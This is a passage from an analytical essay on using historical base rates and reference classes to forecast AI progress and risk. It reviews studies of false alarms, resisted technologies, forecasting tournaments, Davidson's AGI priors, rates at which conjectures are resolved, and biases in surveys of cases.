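AI could still cause many established firms to fail, for reasons that have little to do with Christensen's theory. Kodak, which is not among the 77 cases, is one example. Christensen advised the company on digital cameras, and it won 28% of the North American market before going bankrupt. King argues that Kodak should have used its skill in chemistry to make other products, as its rival Fujifilm did. On this account, Kodak responded to the new technology but chose a business in which it had no advantage and could earn little.

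### The 88 alarms that critics called false

Critics of regulation have their own examples of governments supposedly acting on groundless fears. Hansen and Tickner rechecked 88 of them in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 report from the European Environment Agency. They searched for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few books.

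Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk did not exist. They looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for reviews by national agencies, and consulted individual journal articles only if there were no reviews. They usually did not call an alarm false when expert bodies disagreed.

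| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only one of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The most expensive of the four false alarms was over swine flu. In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came. It stopped after vaccinating 40 million people, when a rare nerve disease was reported among them. The other cases were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, long delays in approving the irradiation of food, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 because of a crop disease that turned out to be mild. Only the saccharin and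 irradiation cases involved fears about a product or technology.

Four out of 88 is about 5%, but that figure depends on the unsettled cases. Counting only the real risks and the false alarms raises it to 12.5%. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be false alarms that regulators had acted on, it would be 41%.

The standard of proof also favours the people who raised the alarm, because it is very hard to show that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. Some of their verdicts are also debatable, such as listing monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators still allow, as a real risk. They accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, and published the full list so that others could try.

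The 11 alarms on which regulators never acted also matter for claims about warnings, as opposed to claims about regulation. The warning linking the MMR vaccine to autism was false in the ordinary sense, since large studies found no link. Hansen and Tickner exclude it because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

The list contains only alarms that somebody publicly called false, so none of these percentages measures how often warnings in general prove false. It leaves out warnings that everyone accepts, which would lower the rate, and false alarms that everyone has forgotten, which would raise it. To find the rate, a researcher would have to follow up every warning that reached a regulator in, say, 1980.

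Hansen and Tickner nevertheless conclude that false alarms are rare compared with real dangers that governments ignored. Their count can't support this comparison, because the agency's reports collected the ignored dangers separately, as case studies of warnings that had come true. The editors of an earlier volume asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones. This suggests that false alarms are rare, but it is much weaker evidence than a count.

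The survey shows that "warnings are always wrong" is false. Critics had picked these 88 alarms as especially foolish, yet nearly a third concerned real risks, including damage to the ozone layer. Any particular warning about AI could still be mistaken, and the swine flu programme shows that acting on a mistaken warning can kill people. Most of the cases also concern chemicals, food and medicine, where scientists can study people or animals already exposed to the hazard. They can't do this for AI systems that don't yet exist.

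### Technologies that people held back from

Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* describes a common argument that resisting AI is as hopeless as hand weavers' resistance to mechanical looms. Lists of important technologies will always seem to support this argument because they include only technologies that went ahead. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for the cases these lists leave out. A case qualifies if somebody had good reason to expect a large gain from a technology but held back because it would harm others or because of ethical objections. This rules out technologies that people dropped because they didn't work or weren't profitable.

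The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching published work, then chose promising ones to study. By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three completed case studies and 11 plausible cases that nobody had investigated, including human genetic engineering, airships and nuclear explosives for construction.

| Case | Estimated value given up | Extent of the restraint |
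|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opponents stopped even small experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Some countries banned it or made it very expensive, while others built it |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic | Rare, but researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018 |

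These estimates measure benefits to society, and it is doubtful how much of that value anyone could have captured as profit. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. Under the project's definition, a technology is hardly a temptation if it benefits everyone without making anyone richer. A company that launched a COVID-19 vaccine two months earlier would have saved many lives but might not have earned much more. Korzekwa thinks the real temptation could have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

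Korzekwa attributes much of the restraint to social norms backed by regulators, who take the blame if they approve something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. Restraint can also reinforce itself. Safety rules made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build, so companies built fewer and had less chance to learn to build them cheaply.

But restraint can also end abruptly. For decades, climate scientists treated geoengineering as taboo. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on geoengineering had risen more than twentyfold.

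Italy's ban on nuclear power refutes the claim that no technology can be stopped. The survey doesn't refute the weaker claim that AI will be very hard to stop everywhere at once. Italy's ban didn't prevent France from building reactors. It still reduced the total risk from nuclear power, since two plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, but a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. Companies also expect to keep much of the money that AI makes. And a nuclear reactor under construction is easy to recognise, while a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine.

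The project can't say how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has counted the temptations to which people gave in.

### Acting decades ahead of a danger

People trying to reduce the risks of advanced AI often have to act years before the danger appears, with little chance to learn from mistakes. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for earlier efforts of this kind. Its benchmark was the work of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to keep research on it from Nazi Germany.

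AI Impacts gathered 20 leads from the internet, friends and colleagues, and a cash bounty. Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each and scored it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. The most heavily weighted were how many years ahead people acted (20 of 44 points) and how little feedback they had while working on a solution (10 points). The others included the severity and novelty of the threat and whether the solution required a complex prediction.

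No case was clearly prescient. The average score was 5.6, and none reached Szilárd's 7.24. Four were poor examples because people were reacting to a problem that already existed or seemed to, as in the geochemist Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol. Two others, preparations for a religious apocalypse and Paul Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb*, relied on highly dubious predictions. AI Impacts thought six cases deserved more research, including work on codes that quantum computers could not break.

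The highest score, 7.11, went to Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria. AI Impacts dates the first documented resistance to more than twenty years later, but doctors were already finding resistant bacteria in hospital patients in the 1940s. Reducing the lead time from twenty years to none would lower the score to about 4 on AI Impacts' scale. The other scores are uncertain too. For more than half the cases, the upper estimate was above Szilárd's score.

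Carl Shulman gave an earlier list of people who acted on long-range forecasts in a comment on the LessWrong post *Can we know what to do about AI?*. He warns that many of the examples are known because the forecasts came true or had a large effect. AI Impacts' search probably favoured famous successes too, so its failure to find a clear case is more striking.

Even efforts that seemed to lack feedback turned out to have some. Switzerland had never tested its mountain fortresses in a war, but its planners could watch which weapons and tactics worked in other countries' wars. AI Impacts suggests two explanations, which the survey can't decide between: feedback may be common, in which case AI developers will probably get some too, or AI may be an unusually difficult case.

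The survey weakens any claim that history offers a proven model for preparing for AI decades in advance, but it doesn't show that such preparation is useless. AI Impacts wanted to know whether earlier efforts had failed or people had seldom tried, and it couldn't tell from a short search that found few real attempts.

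## Base rates in forecasts of AI and how those forecasts scored

A survey can correct a claim about the past without helping much to predict the future. Researchers have tested in experiments whether forecasters do better when they consult earlier cases. Most of their questions were about politics or business disputes and had answers within months, so the results may not carry over to forecasts of AI decades ahead.

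### Forecasts from lists of analogies

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict the outcomes of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. The experts read short descriptions, most of them disguised, and chose from lists of three to six possible outcomes.

Some experts used only their judgement. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10 and matched its outcome to one of the options. Following a rule they had set beforehand, the researchers then took the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast.

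| Method | Number of forecasts | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |

Analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. Part of the gain came from using a rule, rather than the experts' judgment, to turn the analogies into a forecast. Green and Armstrong also asked the experts for their own forecasts after they had listed their analogies, and 42% of these were correct. In the 22 cases where an expert's forecast contradicted the expert's own analogies, the expert was right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

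Eight conflicts is a small sample, and the researchers did not assign experts to the two methods at random. Listing analogies took more effort and drew fewer replies, so the people who did it may have been more careful. Experts who tried to list analogies but couldn't think of any made 44 forecasts, which the researchers counted as unaided judgement. These forecasts were slightly more accurate than the other unaided ones, so counting them this way didn't create the gap between the two methods.

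The experiment gives only limited support for counting cases, because the most accurate rule used only the closest analogy. When Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all 210 analogies, accuracy fell to 39% or 40%. Yet experts who listed at least two analogies were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who listed one. Perhaps people who know more cases are more likely to find a good match. The experts also drew their analogies from memory, so even the combined forecasts weren't based on a defined population of cases.

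Imagining similar cases does not seem to make forecasts more accurate. *Elusive Conflict Experts* quotes a companion study in which novices assumed there were 100 similar situations and estimated how many would end in each way. Their forecasts did not improve. This is unsurprising, because imagining 100 cases adds no information about real ones.

### An hour of training

Better evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to receive training or not. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a 45-minute course that taught people to consider reference classes, average several estimates, extrapolate trends and avoid overconfidence.

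The tournament measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. For a yes-or-no question it is

2 × (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5, and lower scores are better.

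*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports four years of results for people who forecast individually and answered more than 30 questions in a year.

| Year | Trained | Untrained | Score, trained | Score, untrained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 people | 152 people | 0.38 | 0.42 | 10% |
| 2 | 205 | 194 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 12% |
| 3 | 97 | 116 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 6% |
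| 4 | 102 | 131 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 7% |

All four differences were statistically significant. They are modest, but large for a course that took less than an hour.

It is much less clear how much of the gain came from base rates. In the first year, another 113 people took a course that taught them to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases but did not cover reference classes. Their scores improved by 11%. Mellers and colleagues, whose analysis also included people working in teams, found that the course with reference classes did somewhat better. Much of the benefit may therefore come from any training that makes people think more carefully.

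In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that cited comparison classes had an average error of 0.17 on a scale adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the lowest of the ten principles. Forecasts that cited no principle had an average error of 0.37. But the comparison was not randomised, and forecasters who look for comparison classes may be better in other ways too.

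The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* adds that the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Many such questions concern familiar kinds of event, such as a leader losing office. A forecast of when AI will match people at almost everything covers decades and concerns an event with no precedent.

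### A base rate for something that has never happened

Nobody has built AGI, but an observed success rate of zero doesn't show that it is impossible. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to estimate the probability of AGI from this record of failure.

Davidson started with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which gives the chance of success on the next attempt as 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. He counted each year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, as a failed attempt. With 64 failures, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

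The trouble is that Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the very first year. Someone using it in 1956 would have expected AGI within ten years with 91% probability. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a first-year chance, f, that the forecaster has to choose:

chance next year = 1/(1/f + n)

His central value for f is 1/300. By the end of 2020, there had been 65 years without success:

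1/(300 + 65) = 1/365, or about 0.27%

To get the chance of AGI by 2036, we multiply the chances of failure in each of the next 16 years. Nearly everything cancels:

364/365 × 365/366 × … × 379/380 = 364/380

1 − 364/380 ≈ 4.2%

Sixty-five years of failure reduce the yearly chance of AGI by less than a fifth, from 1/300 to 1/365. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries should not be very surprised that it hadn't arrived by then. The choice of f, the initial yearly chance, matters far more. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 12% with f at 1/50 and 1.5% with f at 1/1000.

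Davidson used four reference classes to choose f.

| Reference class | What Davidson counted or assumed | Value of f |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a research field set out to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious view, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Ten attempts, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected in ten years | Below 1/100 |
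| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | The share resolved each year | About 1/170 |

He considers the research fields most relevant to AGI, but all 11 examples are successes. In his model, a median of 75 years corresponds to an f of about 1/76. He set his cautious value at 1/300, about a quarter of that, partly to allow for the missing failures. He had no list of failed fields to count, so this allowance is a judgement, and it affects the answer more than the 65 years of data do.

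Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak. He also measured attempts by researcher-years or growth in computing power instead of calendar years. Both were rising quickly, so more attempts fall in the period before 2036, and his central estimates rose to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. His overall estimate, which combines the approaches and allows that AGI may be impossible, is 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

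A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the approach useless, arguing that AGI research had no clear "first trial" whose chance of success could inform the later ones. Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to describe uncertainty about how much effort AGI will take, and that other models with similar inputs would give similar results.

Davidson acknowledges a more practical problem, which is that the formula ignores how close researchers have come to AGI. If 2026 ends without AGI, the formula will give a chance of 1/371 for 2027, slightly less than it gave for 2021. It will have treated six years of rapid progress only as six more failures. Davidson meant his estimate as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence, and by now that evidence should matter much more than the starting point.

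### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Conjectures are the only one of Davidson's four classes whose figure comes from a proper survey. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and checked in 2020 which of them mathematicians had resolved. The analysis also included conjectures that were still open, treating each as having lasted at least its current age. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the data closely, which implies a yearly chance of resolution of ln 2 ÷ 117, or about 1/170.

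Fame can bias this figure in both directions. An old conjecture may be more likely to appear on Wikipedia if somebody solved it, which makes resolutions look faster. But hard problems also tend to become famous, and a conjecture that somebody proves within a year may never get an article. Both of these effects make resolutions look slower.

In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) also used a Wikipedia list. They could date 144 conjectures, of which 60 were resolved and 84 were open. Their best estimate was that a conjecture had a 1% chance of being resolved each year. They doubted that the rate was really constant, because the number of mathematicians had grown so much. They also found signs that the list was missing many conjectures that had been resolved within a few decades.

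Even a simple rate is easy to misuse. Hisano and Sornette gave a 41% chance that somebody would settle P versus NP, a problem in computer science, by 2024. At 1% a year, a problem still open in 2012 had only about an 11% chance of being settled by then. The 41% matches the chance over the whole period from 1971, when the problem was posed, to 2024, so they seem to have included four decades in which they already knew nobody had solved it.

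In July 2026, The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reported that an Anthropic model had found a counterexample to a conjecture that Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. Stephen Smale had included the conjecture in his 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century. Traders in a small play-money market, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X*, had put the chance that AI would solve any of the open conjectures on Wikipedia's list before 2027 at 13%.

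One such result would not by itself show that the old rate has changed. At a rate of 1/170 a year for each conjecture, a list of 129 should produce about three resolutions every four years. Three or more in a single year would be surprising, with a chance of about 4%.

Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI announced ten more advances by its model Astra, including solutions to three more problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Many mathematicians described such results as a phase transition in what AI can do. Erdős's problems vary greatly in difficulty, so they can't simply be added to the Wikipedia count. Still, the rate for notable conjectures has probably risen well above 1/170, and recounting the same list would show by how much.

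In April, the mathematician Terence Tao warned in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Unreported failures make it much harder to estimate how often AI succeeds when it tries. But they don't affect the rate at which conjectures are solved, because a conjecture that AI fails to solve stays listed as open.

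The change in mathematics also shows a weakness in Davidson's model, which assumes a constant, if unknown, chance of success on each attempt. A new tool can raise that chance for a whole class of problems at once. The 1/170 figure comes from research done almost entirely by people, so it is a poor forecast for research in which AI takes part.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested forecasts about AI more directly. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over four months in 2022. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear war, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

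By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
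| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. All four results depended on progress in language models, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

Both groups overestimated progress on two climate technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on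 climate. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

We would expect this pattern if superforecasters relied more on base rates. Most technologies improve slowly, so a forecaster who starts from the typical case will do relatively well on hydrogen and badly on AI. But the tournament didn't randomly assign forecasters to use base rates, and superforecasters presumably also knew less about AI than the specialists did.

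Their longer-range forecasts suggest that base rates are only part of the explanation. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while specialists gave 9%. Davidson's formula, with f at 1/300, gives about 2% for AGI between 2023 and 2030. The superforecasters' estimate was lower than this figure, even though the formula ignores recent progress, but some of them may have doubted that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists in time.

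The outside view did not do badly overall. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which suit such rules. The comparison covers all 38 questions together, so it doesn't show that extending trends would have predicted the AI results.

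Later forecasters did better on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%, up from 24.5% at the start. The largest miss was on the hacking test Cybench, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

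The later forecasts came from different people and covered a shorter period, so the improvement doesn't prove that forecasters had learned from the earlier misses. But the later forecasters had seen several years of rapid gains in AI, which are a much better reference class for the next year's benchmark scores than technology in general. The 2022 misses may therefore have come more from choosing the wrong base rates than from using base rates at all.

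Near-term scores have not yet shown whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The next set of questions, including the one about Bostrom, will have answers in 2030.

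## Biases that remain when many cases are surveyed

A larger sample reduces a survey's random error. It doesn't correct the errors that arise when the cases are related to one another, the rate has changed since most of them happened, the result depends on the researcher's choices, or AI belongs to none of the classes surveyed.

### Fewer cases than the total suggests

Related cases partly repeat one another, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*. If the cases fall into groups of m, and r is the correlation between cases in the same group, the design effect is

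1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

AI Impacts studied 38 trends in 21 case studies, or 1.81 trends per case study. Nobody has measured how strongly the trends within a case study are correlated, but if r is 0.5:

1 + (1.81 − 1) × 0.5 ≈ 1.4

38 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 27

The share of trends with a large, robust jump is still 32%, but its standard error rises modestly, from 7.5 to 8.9 percentage points. Even a perfect correlation would leave 21 cases.

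However, trends in different case studies can also be related. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, counts as a jump of more than a century in three separate case studies, on the speed of passengers, messages and military payloads. The calculation treats those jumps as unrelated, so 27 is probably too high.

Larger surveys can lose far more information when many of their cases involve the same technology. Comin and Hobijn estimated roughly 830 adoption lags, but these covered only 15 technologies, with about 55 countries for each. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation. Using that share as the intraclass correlation r gives a design effect of about 30, so the 830 lags carry about as much information for predicting a new technology's lag as 28 independent ones. Adding technologies would raise that number, but adding countries would barely change it.

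Countries aren't independent cases either, because neighbours and countries with a shared history tend to resemble each other. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) simulated pairs of national traits that had no effect on each other. When both traits were strongly clustered by region, ordinary regression found a significant relationship in up to 77% of the simulated datasets, instead of the expected 5%. Controlling for latitude, a common remedy, left the rate above 50%. They also reanalysed 12 published correlations, and half could have been zero after accounting for ties between countries. This is a bigger problem for theories about why some countries adopt technologies late than for estimates of the lags themselves.

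Papers can also share data. Nagy and colleagues and Farmer and Lafond took most of their cost records from the same database, so their findings don't independently confirm each other. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) warns that standard methods for pooling results treat each analysis of the same dataset as new data, and so understate the uncertainty.

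### When the rate is changing

An average over a century can badly misstate the present. Averaging all of Agarwal and Gort's innovations, for example, would hide the fall in the length of the typical monopoly from almost 33 years to 3.4. In AI Impacts' data, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin per year before the 1987 breakthrough and by 5.7 kelvin per year after it.

One remedy is to give recent cases more weight. If weights have a half-life of h years, a case that is a years old gets a weight of 0.5^(a/h). The estimated rate is then a weighted share, as in similarity weighting. The price is a smaller effective sample:

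(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose a survey has one case a year for 100 years, and the chance of the outcome has risen steadily from 10% to 50%. A perfect estimate of the current rate would be 50%.

| Half-life of the weights | Average estimate | Effective number of cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 30% | 100 | 5 points |
| 20 years | 40% | 54 | 7 points |
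| 10 years | 44% | 29 | 9 points |
| 5 years | 47% | 14 | 13 points |

The ten-year half-life does best here, with a combined error from bias and chance of about 11 points, compared with 21 for no weighting. A longer half-life would be better if the rate were changing more slowly, but researchers seldom know how fast it is changing.

Change can also go in the other direction. The latest of AI Impacts' ten events with large, robust jumps dates from 1987, so a researcher who gave most weight to recent decades would conclude that such jumps had become rarer since the early twentieth century. No weighting helps if the change is newer than the data. The conjecture survey, for example, ended before AI began solving well-known problems.

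### One dataset, many answers

Many survey results depend on judgements that another researcher might make differently. AI Impacts (2019) calculated a trend's past rate from the first and last data points in its chosen period, instead of fitting a line to all of them, so one odd reading at either end can change the size of the next jump. The choice of curve can matter even more. Fitting a hyperbola to the sizes of British warships removes 17 jumps of ten years or more. Book production made four jumps of more than a century, two of them after the invention of the printing press, but the researcher judged none of the four to be robust.

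To find out how much such choices matter, researchers have given many teams the same data and question. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams submitted their plans before running their models, and all would be co-authors whatever they found. With each team counted equally, about a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. The organisers recorded 107 common analytical choices and the researchers' expertise and beliefs, but could explain less than 5% of the variation in the results.

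Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams tested several hypotheses, since the data had two measures of immigration and six of support for policies, from pensions to housing. Immigration might affect these differently, so part of the spread may not be disagreement at all. But the teams also disagreed in their overall conclusions: 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 called it untestable. (Some teams gave two conclusions.)

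In a later analysis of the same experiment, *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reported that the researchers' views on immigration had influenced their results. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* replied that a coding error had excluded four teams whose results contradicted this. Correcting the error made the effect statistically insignificant.

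A random sample of studies is less alarming than these well-known disputes. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts rechecked one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses found nearly the same effect size as the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion and 2% found the opposite. If technology surveys are similar, their broad findings are more reliable than their exact percentages.

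Researchers who use historical databases must also decide how to treat blanks. One group used a databank of past societies to argue that belief in moralising gods appeared only after societies had grown to about a million people. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that 61% of the data points on these beliefs were missing and that the group had coded them as an absence of belief. Leaving out the blanks, or filling them in by standard methods, reversed the finding. The original researchers retracted their paper, but in *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* they maintain that correcting the errors does not significantly change their main findings. Technology records raise the same problem, since a country may have had tractors even if its yearbook lists none.

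### Rules, blind coding and negative cases

Fixing the rules in advance stops researchers from choosing them to suit the result, but different researchers may still choose different rules, as Breznau's teams did.

Stricter common rules have had mixed results. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025), 146 teams estimated how an American immigration policy affected full-time work under three sets of rules. With few restrictions, the middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. When the organisers prescribed a research design, the range widened to 4.0 points, largely because some teams didn't follow it properly. It narrowed to 2.4 points when the organisers also supplied cleaned data, although the fall in variance was not statistically significant. Data preparation seems to be a major source of disagreement, so a technology survey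 needs precise rules for which records to accept and someone to check that the coders follow them.

Blind coding hides information that could sway a judgement. For example, a coder could choose the curve for a trend without knowing the technology or seeing the next data point. Blinding is harder when experts recognise famous cases from the numbers alone.

Publishing the negative cases lets other people recode the whole survey. AI Impacts' spreadsheet includes the trends that never jumped, but confidentiality agreements prevent Flyvbjerg from releasing many of his project records. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* goes further by encouraging journals and funders to consider requesting independent analyses when it is crucial to know whether a conclusion is robust.

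With AI, such reanalysis takes much less work but is also easier to abuse. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used AI models to run 4,946 analyses of three datasets, and an AI auditor approved 67% of them. Depending on the dataset, AI analysts told to search hard for confirmation supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than those told it was implausible. The instructions also shifted the results among approved analyses. A researcher could use this method to show how much a survey's result depends on its rules, or run it many times and publish only the most convenient answer.

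### Whether AI belongs to any of the classes

The economist Robin Hanson applies the outside view to AI on a very large scale. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he describes history as a series of abrupt transitions to much faster growth and argues that machine intelligence could cause another. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, the number of farmers doubled every 860 years, and the modern economy doubles about every 15 years. Each transition made growth 57 to 267 times as fast. Another speed-up in that range would cut the doubling time to between three and 14 weeks, while Hanson's own extrapolation was one to two weeks.

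In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky objects that disputants pick rival reference classes, which he calls "reference class tennis". Another writer had classed the belief that AI will transform the world with prophecies of a new age, which supposedly always fail. Yudkowsky could reply by classing AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, a comparison that suggests people will underestimate the change. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that AI belonged to their class.

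Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for familiar tasks, where a new case resembles past cases about as much as they resemble one another. In one experiment, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they usually finished. He thinks self-improving AI is too different from past cases for the outside view to apply, and prefers to reason about causes even if that allows only vague predictions.

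Hanson replied that he had made many other arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. He considers the inside and outside views two ends of a continuum, and suggests judging concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" by how useful they have been to earlier forecasters. The test is reasonable, but someone would still have to decide which earlier forecasts were relevant.

Yudkowsky's comparison with a barrel is a weaker reason to exclude AI than it might seem, because pyramids and superconductors have little in common with each other, just as AI has little in common with either. But AI does differ from both in a more important way, since it may help to design its successors.

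Kokotajlo argues in *Taboo "Outside View"* that the term "outside view" has become too vague to be useful. He has heard people apply it to extending a trend, deferring to experts and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class, yet the other methods gain credibility from the evidence for reference classes. He recommends dropping the terms "inside view" and "outside view" and naming the specific method instead. He would call a comparison with only a few, loosely similar cases an analogy, which seems the right word for Hanson's argument from four kinds of growth.

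One reviewer replied that the distinction between "outside" and "inside" views is useful even if people misuse it, and that asking them what they mean would be enough. Another reader uses "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder advice sensible but stood by his own. The reviewer's advice is probably enough, because a forecaster who states the reference class and the number of cases has already answered Kokotajlo's main complaint.

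Doubt about whether AI belongs to a class can matter more than any error in the class's base rate. Suppose the base rate is 10% and a forecaster is 70% sure that AI belongs to the class. If it doesn't, the survey provides no evidence about AI, and the chance could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall chance is therefore between 7% (0.7 × 10%) and 37% (7% + 30%). Surveying a thousand more cases would make the 10% more precise but leave the range 30 points wide.

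### The likely direction of each bias

Dependence between cases mainly makes the margin of error too narrow and doesn't shift the estimate in a predictable direction. The other errors, along with the way researchers found their cases, often shift it in one direction.

| Type of survey | Likely direction of bias | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for sudden jumps | Jumps look too common | Researchers chose trends that seemed likely to jump |
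| Cost records | Improvement looks too fast, and jumps look too rare | Short-lived products are missing, and some studies drop products that didn't improve |
| Improvement rates estimated from patents | Abandoned fields look too fast | All the technologies used for calibration survived |
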